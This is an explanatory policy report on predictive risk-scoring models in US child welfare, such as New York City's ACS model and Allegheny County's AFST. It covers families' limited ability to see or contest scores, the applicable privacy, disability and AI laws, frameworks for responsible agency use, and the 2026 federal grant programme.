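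New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) scores every child in an active investigation on about the tenth day. The city's Office of Technology & Innovation describes the model in the city's annual list of automated tools, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The model predicts whether there will be a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, and each case takes the score of its highest-scoring child. Of the roughly 50,000 investigations ACS conducts each year, a quality assurance unit reviews the 3,000 or so with the highest scores, about 6 percent.

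A review can change what happens to a family, although the city says the model only selects cases for review and does not support decisions about services. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist may meet the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives, referring the family to services and consulting the agency's family court lawyers.

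ACS has not studied how the extra review affects families, and its spokesperson told The Markup that a suitable experiment was not feasible. This is hard to accept given the trials in Colorado and Northampton County. ACS cannot review every case with a score close to the cut-off, so it could choose among them at random.

#### What the model uses

The Markup obtained an internal audit of the model through a public records request. The audited version used 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The variables included the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls about the child. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) also lists whether the parent was abused as a child and how the family managed its money.

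The auditors found that this version identified past cases of harm better than ACS's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one or the caretaker had abused drugs. They also warned that, because severe harm is rare, its predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". According to Defector, they found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups, which ACS attributed partly to real differences and partly to bias.

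Some of this is now out of date because ACS retrained the model in 2025, after New York City's 2024 list showed no update for that year. ACS trained the new version on about 815,000 observations of investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, and tested it on another 205,000. The new version also covers families on a less adversarial track called CARES. The digital rights group EFF was describing the older version when it objected in 2025 that the variables came only from 2013 and 2014 cases.

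The city's 2026 entry says the model uses only ACS's own records, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. The entry does not list the variables, so a parent cannot tell whether the model still uses her age or neighbourhood.

#### What families and lawyers learn

The Markup found that ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case. Several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the model from The Markup's reporter. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in *discovery*, the evidence the other side must give her office in a court case, suggests that ACS used such a tool.

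The city confirms that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. This makes sense because an investigator who does not know a score cannot defer to it, but it also keeps the score out of the case file, where a lawyer would look for it. ACS could continue to keep scores from investigators and give the family's lawyer a record of the flag once the investigation ends or the case reaches court.

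According to Defector, ACS considers public oversight unnecessary because its tools only prioritise cases for staff to review. ACS has also refused a records request for the algorithm, citing an exemption for information that could endanger someone's life or safety.

Families may have reason to contest a low score too. The city's list includes another ACS model, which ranks families in prevention services by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter. ACS uses it as one of several ways to find candidates for 100 housing vouchers. A family with a low score might miss out on a voucher and would not know that the ranking had contributed.

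### Correcting the records behind a score

A parent who can't see a score can still try to correct the records it uses. In Pennsylvania, a person investigators have named as responsible for abuse has 90 days to ask the state to amend or remove the finding. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a report that stands can remain available to the AFST for five years and 120 days after the report or the end of services, or until the child turns 23. This appeal is of little use against the neglect referrals that the AFST scores, because they often lead to no comparable finding.

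New York parents also have 90 days to challenge a substantiated report. The state seals unfounded reports and deletes them after ten years, but ACS can consult them when someone reports the family again. Jasmine Mitchell, whom ACS investigated twice without confirming an allegation, told The Markup, "I'm still in the database." The federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), which attaches conditions to state grants, expressly allows agencies to keep unsubstantiated reports in their files for future risk assessments.

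An appeal can correct a false finding, but a score can also be wrong when the records behind it are accurate. For example, a county's matching software might attach another man's jail booking to a father with the same name. The jail has nothing to correct, only the county can see the bad match, and the father has no reason to ask about it. Faulty queries caused the same problem in Allegheny County, where families received wrong scores until 2019 even though their original records could be accurate.

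Allegheny's screeners can use a function in the software to report a score that looks wrong. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. The county could give parents a similar function that shows them the entries about themselves and lets them report mistakes.

### Challenging a score in court

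The US Constitution's guarantee of *due process* prevents a state from taking custody of a child without fair procedures, usually notice of the case and a chance to answer it. A parent facing removal can therefore challenge the agency's evidence before a judge. But the AFST and the New York model affect earlier decisions, and courts generally do not require a hearing before an agency opens or intensifies an investigation. CAPTA requires states to have investigators tell parents about the allegations at first contact, but it does not require them to disclose a risk score.

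The agency can argue that the score no longer matters once a judge hears the case. Dalton made a version of this argument to the Associated Press, noting that a court case has "attorneys on both sides and a judge" and evidence for them to examine. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher, replied that the first decision has the most impact, because contact with the hotline or an investigator raises the chance of removal. Both points are right, since a judge who rejects weak evidence of neglect still cannot undo an unwarranted investigation.

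Courts have considered secret scores in other fields. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim over performance scores that they could not check. The scores came from software by SAS, which also built Los Angeles County's AURA. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but suggested that the school district might have to stop using secret scores to dismiss teachers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in 2016, when it let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the supplier kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score could not be decisive.

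The Houston case is more useful to parents, but they would have to persuade a court to extend its reasoning from losing a job to being investigated. Their best argument in Allegheny would rest on the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default. New York's model affects only how closely ACS reviews an investigation it has already opened, so a constitutional claim there would be weaker.

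#### Trade secrets and confidential files

Trade secrecy does not explain why parents in either place can't see their scores. ACS built its model itself, and Allegheny gives out the AFST's weights on request. Richard Wexler, who directs NCCPR, was therefore wrong about Allegheny when he told the ABA Journal that agencies do not reveal how much each data point weighs. Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle with commercial tools such as Rapid Safety Feedback, whose scores even Eiermann could not obtain for research.

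Confidentiality law is a weak reason for withholding a score from the family it concerns. The law protects families from outsiders, and CAPTA permits states to release records to the people a report is about while protecting the caller's identity. Confidentiality also makes outside scrutiny harder. Because Pennsylvania's family court hearings are closed and their records are sealed, the Associated Press could not identify any family that the AFST had flagged for mandatory investigation.

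Explaining a score raises a harder privacy problem, because the AFST uses records about everyone named in a referral. If the county told a mother that her former partner's addiction treatment had raised the score, it would reveal his medical history. It could still give her the score, tell her whether a protocol applied, and show her the records about her.

### Disability law and the Justice Department

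Two anonymous sources said that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department had cited the Associated Press's investigation when urging them to file formal complaints, according to a follow-up story carried by WESA, *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Several complaints filed in the autumn of 2022 alleged that the AFST could harm families with disabilities. The county said it had not heard from the department, and the developers said they were unaware of any scrutiny.

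Frank filed a complaint for Andrew and Lauren Hackney. Andrew had lasting effects from a stroke, and Lauren had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The couple had brought their seven-month-old daughter to hospital on a doctor's advice because she was not eating enough, and the county took her into custody. Frank told the ABA Journal that a caseworker later said to the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

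If that account is accurate, someone broke the county's rule that caseworkers are not supposed to know the score. The public heard about the remark from the parents' lawyer, who heard it from the parents, and it does not show that the score influenced the removal. The family could not check the remark without seeing the score or the county's access logs.

According to Frank, the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. It declined to comment, and it does not appear to have announced a finding, a settlement or a decision to close the matter. In 2026, Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* mentioned the reported scrutiny but no outcome. The county still uses the AFST, but that does not show that the department found the tool lawful.

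#### The arguments under disability law

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits state and local governments, including child protection agencies, from discriminating against disabled people. The Justice Department found that Arizona's agency had violated the law, in part by failing to communicate effectively with parents and children with hearing disabilities.

It is less clear whether the ADA forbids using disability records in a risk score. Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues that it prohibits screening criteria that single out disabled people. Traci LaLiberte, a child welfare researcher, objects that such records measure characteristics people can't change rather than their behaviour. Putnam-Hornstein answers that she knows of no risk tool, manual or computerised, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. The county adds that the data help predict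 removal and that disabled parents may need more support.

Neither common practice nor predictive value alone is a legal defence for using the records. Federal regulations require an agency's safety rules to rest on actual risks rather than generalisations about disabled people. The county could reply that a high score leads to an investigation, where someone looks at the particular parent. It would have more trouble showing that it needs the records, since the ACLU's audit found that leaving them out barely changed the model's overall accuracy.

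A parent can file an Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) complaint with the government or sue. In either case, it helps to show that a disability record changed what the agency did, but the parent can't see the score, which is the evidence for this.

Claims of racial discrimination are even harder to pursue. The Constitution and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers agencies that receive federal money, let private individuals sue over intentional discrimination. The AFST does not use race, so most complaints about it concern *disparate impact*, an unequal effect that may be unintended. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so they have had to rely on federal agencies to enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered those agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

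### Privacy and consent

The United States has no general data protection law that covers county governments. The federal Privacy Act applies to federal agencies, and the broad privacy laws in many states mostly regulate businesses. Separate laws protect particular kinds of records.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts what doctors, hospitals and insurers may disclose, but lets them report suspected child abuse without the parent's consent. A stricter federal rule covers addiction treatment records and generally requires the patient's written consent for disclosure. A treatment programme may report suspected abuse, but the underlying records stay protected. A county that puts these records into a model therefore needs to identify the consent or exception that allows it. Patients can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services about a breach of either rule, but HIPAA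 gives them no right to sue.

Consent means less when the agency asking for it can remove a parent's children. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, which draws on interviews with parents in New York, reports that caseworkers collect details of parents' finances, housing and mental health while the parents fear separation. One parent's therapist had reported the family. A parent may agree to release a medical file because refusing could look like poor cooperation, which often counts against families on manual risk-assessment forms. An agency that later uses the file in a model can't reasonably claim that the parent freely agreed to that use.

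### Rules for government use of AI

Several newer rules deal directly with automated systems. Most predictive tools in child welfare advise staff, so it matters whether a rule covers decision support or only decisions a machine makes alone.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Federal officials |
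| New York City Local Law 35 (2021) | City agencies | Yes | City officials, through annual reports |
| Connecticut's law on government AI (2023) | State agencies, including the child protection agency | Yes, if the tool informs or materially supports a decision | State officials |
| Texas's AI law (in force since January 2026) | Businesses and government bodies | Its notice duty covers only AI that people interact with | State attorney general |
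| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Developers and users doing business in the state | Yes, if the tool is a substantial factor in a listed kind of decision | State attorney general |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Public and private bodies that handle personal data | Partly | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Suppliers and users, including public authorities | Yes, for listed high-risk uses | National authorities |

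#### United States

Under the White House memo, AI is *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it does not bind Allegheny or New York. Even if it did, families could not sue under it.

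The federal government could impose similar duties through grants. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services offered states $6 million to pilot predictive models in child welfare, Route Fifty reports. The department could require states that take the money to tell families about their scores and let them appeal. A federal report recommending the models already says that agencies need to be open about how the models work.

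Most of what the public knows about the 2025 retraining comes from reporting under New York City's law. For that year, 19 agencies reported 86 tools. The law requires agencies to describe their tools to the public, but it doesn't require them to tell a family that a tool affected its case. According to The Markup, a proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to carry out a civil rights audit before using an automated decision tool, tell the people it was used on, and let them contest the decision.

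Connecticut's AI law suits advisory scores better than most such laws, and it covers child protection because the state runs that service itself. It requires officials to list AI systems and assess them for discrimination, but it gives families who are scored no right of appeal. Texas requires government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, such as a chatbot. This does not help a parent whose family is scored after a hotline call, because the parent never interacts with the scoring tool.

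Colorado's law covers "consequential" decisions, including those about essential government services, but the 2024 text does not mention child protection investigations. It is also unclear whether a county counts as doing business in the state, although a company that sells the county a model probably does. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, so a parent's lawyer would need to check the current text and start date.

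#### European Union

The GDPR gives people a general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. This right may apply even when a caseworker is involved, though an agency might argue otherwise. In a 2023 credit-scoring case, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a child welfare risk score might count if it normally triggers an investigation, but probably not if staff often ignore it.

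Other GDPR rights apply even when a human makes the final decision. People can usually see the data an authority holds about them and have errors corrected, although national law can restrict this to protect an investigation or another person. For automated decisions covered by the rule above, they can also demand a meaningful explanation. In 2025 the same court held that a company can't refuse to give this explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. A regulator or judge must see the disputed information and weigh the competing interests.

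The EU AI Act covers decision support more directly. Authorities that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties would give families much of what they lack in Allegheny and New York.

These duties may not cover every child protection tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, but it does not name models that rank reports of maltreatment. A tool that allocates family support therefore fits the list better than a hotline tool. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027. Even under the original timetable, public authorities had until August 2030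 to make many existing systems comply.

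## Responsible data science practices for agencies

Families have few legal means to see or contest a score, so much depends on what agencies do voluntarily. Several groups have published advice for agencies. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) divides the development and use of a model into seven steps, from choosing the decision it will support to monitoring the finished tool. The paper builds on a 2020 framework by Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues, which it cites for the view that a model must be transparent to justify its use in high-stakes decisions, and that agencies usually adopt one to improve on the accuracy of current practice.

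Two research centres, Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall, one of which employs Chor, wrote the policy brief *Making the Most of Predictive Analytics* (2018) for American officials. In England, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) wrote *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* for What Works for Children's Social Care, the organisation that tested the English models described above. They drew on a roundtable of 31 stakeholders and a workshop with 10 family members. Veale's *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (2019) made 20 recommendations about the planned programme for newborns that became Hello Baby.

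### Ten steps and who checks them

These proposals describe the evidence an agency should produce in more detail than they describe anyone's power to reject it. The last column of the table therefore lists the power each checker would need for the check to have any effect.

| Step | Evidence to produce | Who checks | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether prediction fits | The decision, the action that follows a score, and simpler alternatives | Agency head and the staff who make the decision | Refuse to start |
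| Choose data and target outcome | A definition of the outcome and a reason for each sensitive record | Stakeholder group and legal adviser | Strike out an outcome or a record |
| Test the model | Accuracy on later cases, by group, at the planned threshold | Analysts who did not build it | Block the launch |
| Consult families | Their proposals and the agency's answer to each | Panel of affected families | Delay the launch until the agency answers |
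| Ethics review | A published report with conditions | Outside reviewers | Withhold approval until the agency meets them |
| Publish the method | The model, or a full description of it | Researchers and journalists | See data and publish freely |
| Run a trial | Results for similar families with and without scores | Independent evaluator | Publish whatever the result |
| Train staff | A test of what staff understand | Supervisors | Deny access to staff who fail |
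| Monitor | Recalculated scores, overrides and outcomes by group | A named quality unit | Switch off the display |
| Apply a stopping rule | Limits written down before launch | A body outside the agency | End the tool's use |

### Choosing a decision, an outcome and the data

Chor and colleagues want an agency to begin by stating who makes the decision it hopes to improve, when they make it and about whom, and what staff can do with a prediction. A goal such as helping hotline staff "do a better job" is too vague. In their example, the agency lists, on the first day of each month, the 100 foster children most likely to have to change placements within six months, and uses the list to fill a support programme with 100 places. The developers then know to measure how many of those 100 children would have had to move without the programme. The number of places also affects the choice of model,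 because the model that is best at picking 100 children may not be the best at picking 500.

The agency should also test a simpler method, such as ranking children by one or two facts. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) treats manual tools as the status quo and reports that about two-thirds of states use a version of the Structured Decision Making risk tool. An agency in one of those states could score the same past cases with its current tool and the model before buying the model. It should also check whether staff act on the ratings they already have. If they don't, as Nash found in Los Angeles, more accurate predictions won't help much.

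The Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall recommend that agencies predict events that are serious but common enough to model. This rules out deaths, which are too rare in a single agency's data. They also want staff and stakeholders to debate the definition of harm over time and have a say in which variables the model uses.

The proposals conflict over how much data to collect. Chor and colleagues favour starting with a wide range of records because machine learning can handle many overlapping predictors. The Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall prefer records of a family's needs and strengths to records of the agency's past actions, such as earlier placements, because those actions may have resulted from biased decisions. Relying on needs and strengths would weaken the feedback loops described earlier, but it is hard at a hotline because the agency has never assessed many of the families.

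Veale applies the European principle of *data minimisation*, keeping only the data a purpose requires, to the scores. The county would replace any score too low to qualify for a service with the word "Ineligible" and delete the other scores once staff no longer needed them.

Developers could reasonably consider a wide range of records at first, then justify keeping each sensitive group by how much worse the model performs without it. Allegheny's juvenile probation records might well have failed that test, since the ACLU's auditors found that removing them barely changed the AUC.

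### Testing on later cases and by group

A model has to work on future cases, so Chor and colleagues recommend training it on earlier records and testing it on later ones. In their example, developers train a model on children in foster care up to January 1, 2019, using the moves known by June 1. They then compare its predictions for children in care on June 1 with what happens to those children over the next six months. Repeating this for several dates shows whether the model stays accurate when policies change.

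The developers must also remove any data staff recorded after the decision. For example, a clinical assessment that workers overwrite each year may contain information from after the event the model is supposed to predict, which would make the model seem more accurate in testing than it is.

Chor and colleagues choose the measure for comparing groups according to what the agency will do with the prediction. Their placement programme offers help to a limited number of children, so they would compare, for each racial group, what share of the children who need help are on the list. If a flag led to punitive action, the families flagged by mistake would matter more. They want the agency to explain its choice of measure publicly. This method is hard to apply to hotline screening because an investigation can be punitive for one family and helpful for another.

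Veale puts less trust in such measures and advises the county to "resist becoming a poster child for statistical fairness". If a model serves one group badly, he recommends that the county first consider changing its services or outreach. Oregon, by contrast, corrected its scores by race.

### Consultation, ethics review and publication

All the proposals call for agencies to involve families, but they differ in how much influence families would have. Chor and colleagues would involve families throughout, with help from advocacy groups that know which questions to ask, such as when a score could count against a parent. Leslie and colleagues recommend "consent-based practices" for designing, buying and introducing models, which goes further than consultation because people asked for consent can refuse.

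An ethics review can influence the choice of tool only if it happens before the agency commits to one. Leslie and colleagues organise their review around three questions: "Should we be doing this?", "Can we do this right?" and "What is to be done?" An agency that has already signed a contract is likely to skip the first question and start with the second.

Veale recommends that agencies publish the whole model unless someone could use it to reconstruct the personal data behind it. This is usually hard to do with regression models such as the AFST. If the agency cannot release the model, it can publish a *model card*, which describes the model's inputs, target, performance for each group and maintenance arrangements. Families should be able to get an explanation and see the data used about them. But Veale doubts that a woman who has just given birth should have to check the system herself,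 so he also wants the county to give researchers and journalists access to its software, data and staff.

### From trial to routine use

Chor and colleagues recommend a field trial in one region, or with some of the caseworkers, before full use, because good results on old cases don't show what staff will do with a score. The trial should record whether workers follow or override the model, whether families then get services, and whether children do better.

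Such trials need enough cases to detect an effect. Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that maltreatment is uncommon even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visiting, so researchers must enrol many families. Suppose a service for newborns halves removals before age three. In Hello Baby's test data, about 2 percent of all babies had been removed from home by that age, compared with 20 percent of the top-scoring group. A trial open to every family would need roughly 2,300 families in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, while a trial limited to the top-scoring group would need about 200.

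The plan that Veale reviewed would have offered the intensive service to 240 high-scoring families a year and given another 110 only the ordinary services. He asked whether the county could instead compare the 240 with families at other hospitals, or let health workers reassess the 110. Reassessment would be kinder to families in obvious need, but it would move some of them out of the comparison group, so the trial might have to be larger.

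Training should prepare staff to disagree with the model. Some workers in Douglas County wrongly assumed that the model used criminal records, a mistake that a short test after training could have revealed. Veale adds that staff need supervisors who welcome dissent and time to examine each case. He worried that overrides would become rarer as workers who had never screened without a score replaced those who had. Cheng and Chouldechova later found that newer Allegheny screeners followed the score slightly more closely.

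A tool's accuracy can decline after it is put into use, as laws, record-keeping and families' circumstances change. Chor and colleagues want a named unit to track accuracy, fairness, shifts in the data and how workers use the scores. The agency should also decide in advance how to correct errors, for example by contacting a child who missed a service because of a mistake. Veale also suggests seeking feedback from front-line staff, who may notice a change in families' lives before it shows up in the data.

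Simple checks can reveal widespread scoring errors. During the AFST's first 17 months, only 22 percent of displayed scores matched the later corrected ones. If analysts had recalculated 50 scores from the original records each week, they would have found about 39 discrepancies each time. Some would have had innocent explanations, but the analysts would soon have noticed the pattern.

In Chor and colleagues' framework, bad monitoring results lead to retraining. An agency also needs a rule for withdrawing a tool, with limits set before anyone is attached to the tool. What Works for Children's Social Care set its 65 percent standard before seeing its results, so it could not lower the standard afterwards without people noticing. An agency could commit to hiding all scores if too many of them change when recalculated, and to ending the programme if a trial shows no benefit by a fixed date. Someone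 outside the agency should be able to enforce the commitment to end the programme, because the officials who bought the tool have the most to lose by admitting that it failed.

### Should some uses be off limits?

The proposals all call for people to make the final decisions and for agencies to explain their models. They differ on whether good practice can make any use of these models acceptable.

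| Proposal | Position on limits |
|---|---|
| Chor and colleagues | Applies the same steps to any decision, from screening to reunification |
| Dare and Gambrill | Accept hotline scoring under conditions; see a harder consent problem in scoring every newborn |
| Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall | Scores should not drive legal decisions such as ending parental rights |
| Veale | The newborn model should lead only to voluntary help, never to an investigation |
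| Leslie and colleagues | Agencies must first justify using machine learning at all |

Leslie and colleagues name three conditions that might make a model unjustifiable however well it works: budget cuts, an unprepared organisation or workforce, and existing cycles of poverty and discrimination. A council that buys a model because it can no longer afford enough social workers might meet the first two conditions before it tests the software.

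Under a framework made up only of steps, an agency could define its decision, test its model, consult families and document everything, and still use the result for something it should not do. The Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall avoid part of this problem by steering agencies towards questions about priority, such as which families to help first. New York City, for example, used models to choose which families leaving services should get an extra meeting, and to compare service providers whose clients had similar risks.

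Agencies would lose little by keeping scores out of proceedings to end parental rights, because by then the court has direct evidence about the family. They would lose more by banning scores at the hotline, where staff must choose which calls to investigate with or without a score. There is some evidence from Allegheny that staff miss fewer endangered children when they have one. Veale's rule against investigations fits a programme for newborns much better than a hotline, since nobody has reported those families.

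Any limit also has to remain in force when an agency's leadership changes. Veale explains that deleting scores is not enough, because an agency that keeps the model and the records can recalculate them. He recommends a public pledge that is as legally binding as possible, that outsiders can enforce, and that officials cannot change without announcing it.

### What Allegheny's reviewers advised

Allegheny followed more of these steps than most agencies, and before most of the advice existed. It chose its developers through an open competition in 2014 and commissioned an ethics review before launch. It also hired two other organisations, Stanford University and Hornby Zeller Associates, to evaluate how the tool was introduced and what effects it had. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the ethics review by Dare and Gambrill and its own reply in a collection dated March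 2017, seven months after the launch.

Dare and Gambrill judged the tool ethically appropriate "subject to the recommendations in this report". The county agreed but did not adopt all of the recommendations.

| Reviewers' advice | County's reply | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules for data about people who are not the main concern of a call | Not a relevant concern, since screeners could already see the data | Auditors found that each extra person on a referral made an old record more likely to count |
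| Teach staff about errors and confirmation bias | Three hours of training, with real referrals to discuss | Interviewed screeners did not understand the model well |
| Monitor the tool continuously | Weekly reports, with analysts on site in the early weeks | Faulty queries produced wrong scores until February 2019 |
| Restrict who sees the scores | Only trained workers who need them | A caseworker reportedly told two parents that the machine had labeled them high-risk |
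| Make sure the help that follows works | The first concern is finding the right children to investigate | The main Allegheny study did not measure whether services helped |

The monitoring failure is the most instructive because the county had taken the advice seriously. According to APHSA's webinar slides, staff fixed some bugs in November 2016, three months after launch. The faulty queries remained for more than two years after those repairs. The county's written monitoring plan was reasonable, but it apparently did not include routinely comparing displayed scores with the original records.

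The county told the reviewers that a score should never override a worker's clinical judgement, but when the tool launched, high scores triggered a "mandatory screen-in" that only a supervisor could set aside.

The other answer concerned *field screens*, in which staff gather more information about a family before the screening decision. The county had required these for all children under seven. The developers found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children when a field screen was required. For older children, who did not require one, screeners were more inclined to screen in Black children than White children. Dare and Gambrill concluded that field screens appeared to correct for bias. The county then lowered the age for compulsory field screens and gave staff more discretion to order them. It said this was consistent with the review, although the evidence favoured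 compulsory screens.

The review was limited because Dare and Gambrill took their description of the tool from two papers by its developers, and they could advise the county but not stop it. Most of the later discoveries came from people with more independence or better data, including the ACLU's auditors and the Associated Press. The county deserves some of the credit because it gave the auditors and other researchers the records they needed.

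The county followed some of Veale's recommendations with Hello Baby, but it did not make the binding pledge, the recommendation that would have most limited its future choices.

### The federal programme of 2026

In 2026 the US government promoted predictive models in child welfare, first with an issue brief and then with grants. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) has published conflicting dates for the brief and the roundtable behind it. Its publication page dates the roundtable to December 2025 and the brief to March 5, 2026, but its May 28 press release, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), puts both a year earlier. The press release is almost certainly wrong, because StateScoop reported the roundtable as news in December 2025. *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), an article by the research company Mathematica, also dates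 the brief to 2026.

The brief is more enthusiastic about predictive models than the evidence warrants. It says agencies have successfully used them across the whole range of child welfare decisions, but then lists uses that "include or could include" hotline screening, staffing and matching children with foster carers, without making clear which of these any agency has tried. It also says trials and quasi-experiments show a potential to improve safety and reduce disparities, which is fair if "potential" is read cautiously. Route Fifty reports that ACF thinks the benefits outweigh the risks but warns that the tools cannot replace a strong workforce.

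The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) set out the grant rules in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). Ten agencies would share $6 million over three years, each receiving at most $600,000. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, so counties such as Allegheny and Douglas, which have the most experience, could take part only as partners. ACF says it wants to extend to whole states what counties have tested, but Eiermann found that the effects of scores varied between counties for reasons he could not explain.

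Grantees must do much of what the published frameworks recommend:

- set up governance for the data and the model
- involve families and community groups in design and oversight
- combine the model with professional judgement
- recalibrate the model and check that the risk threshold suits the area
- allow staff to override the result
- share what they learn with other agencies

The Children's Bureau, the part of ACF that runs the programme, reviews and approves each project's planning stages before the agency can begin. This provision is stronger than anything in the frameworks, because the Bureau could refuse a model with a poor target outcome or no plan for testing. But ACF is also promoting the technology, and the project requirements include no rule for withdrawing a tool and no duty to tell a family its score.

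#### Evaluation and fairness in the grants

Evaluation accounted for only 10 of the 120 points reviewers could award in the competition, compared with 40 for the applicant's experience and capacity. The evaluation criteria cover tracking progress, managing data and using the results to improve the project, but they do not require a comparison group. An agency could therefore get full marks without planning to test whether children did better than they would have without the model.

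Another 10 points went to applicants that had joined, or intended to join, the administration's foster care initiative, A Home for Every Child. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, every state has now joined, so those points can't have done much to separate states' applications.

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) gives grant applicants credit for experience with equity and reducing bias but, as far as the law allows, bars them from spending grant money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. It is unclear whether comparing a model's error rates for Black and White children would count as such research. A cautious agency might avoid the comparison or pay for it from other funds. Skipping the comparison would be a serious loss, because it is a basic test of whether a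 model works, and ACF's own brief promotes the tools partly as a way to reduce disparities. ACF could resolve the doubt by stating that grantees may use grant money to test accuracy by race.

#### The ten grantees

ACF received 21 applications and chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some plan to rank hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". That distinction offers less protection than it seems to, because the AFST is also decision support, yet it makes investigation the default for high scores.

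Nebraska will build and maintain its predictive model itself, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). This avoids the secrecy that came with commercial tools in Illinois and Los Angeles. The state also promises a governance framework, staff training and an evaluation.

Nebraska's aims are very broad, however. The state wants to identify families at risk before a crisis, and also to support decisions about intervention, placement, reunification and continuing services. Each use needs its own target outcome, and identifying families before a crisis raises the consent problem that Dare and Gambrill saw in scoring families nobody has reported. A press release wouldn't include all the details of a project plan, but Nebraska would need to separate these uses before it could test any of them properly.

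Adams said that the federal government will pay half of a state's qualifying costs for such models at any time, so other states don't have to wait for another round of grants. The duties in the grant notice apply only to the ten grantees, so a state that uses this other funding may face fewer conditions.

ACF plans to evaluate the pilots quickly by tracking them alongside data from A Home for Every Child, which aims to have a foster home available for every child who needs one. The ratio of foster homes to children can improve because a state recruits more foster carers or changes its removal policy, so it cannot show a model's effect. A state could measure that effect much better by introducing its tool first in randomly chosen counties and comparing them with counties that do not have it yet.
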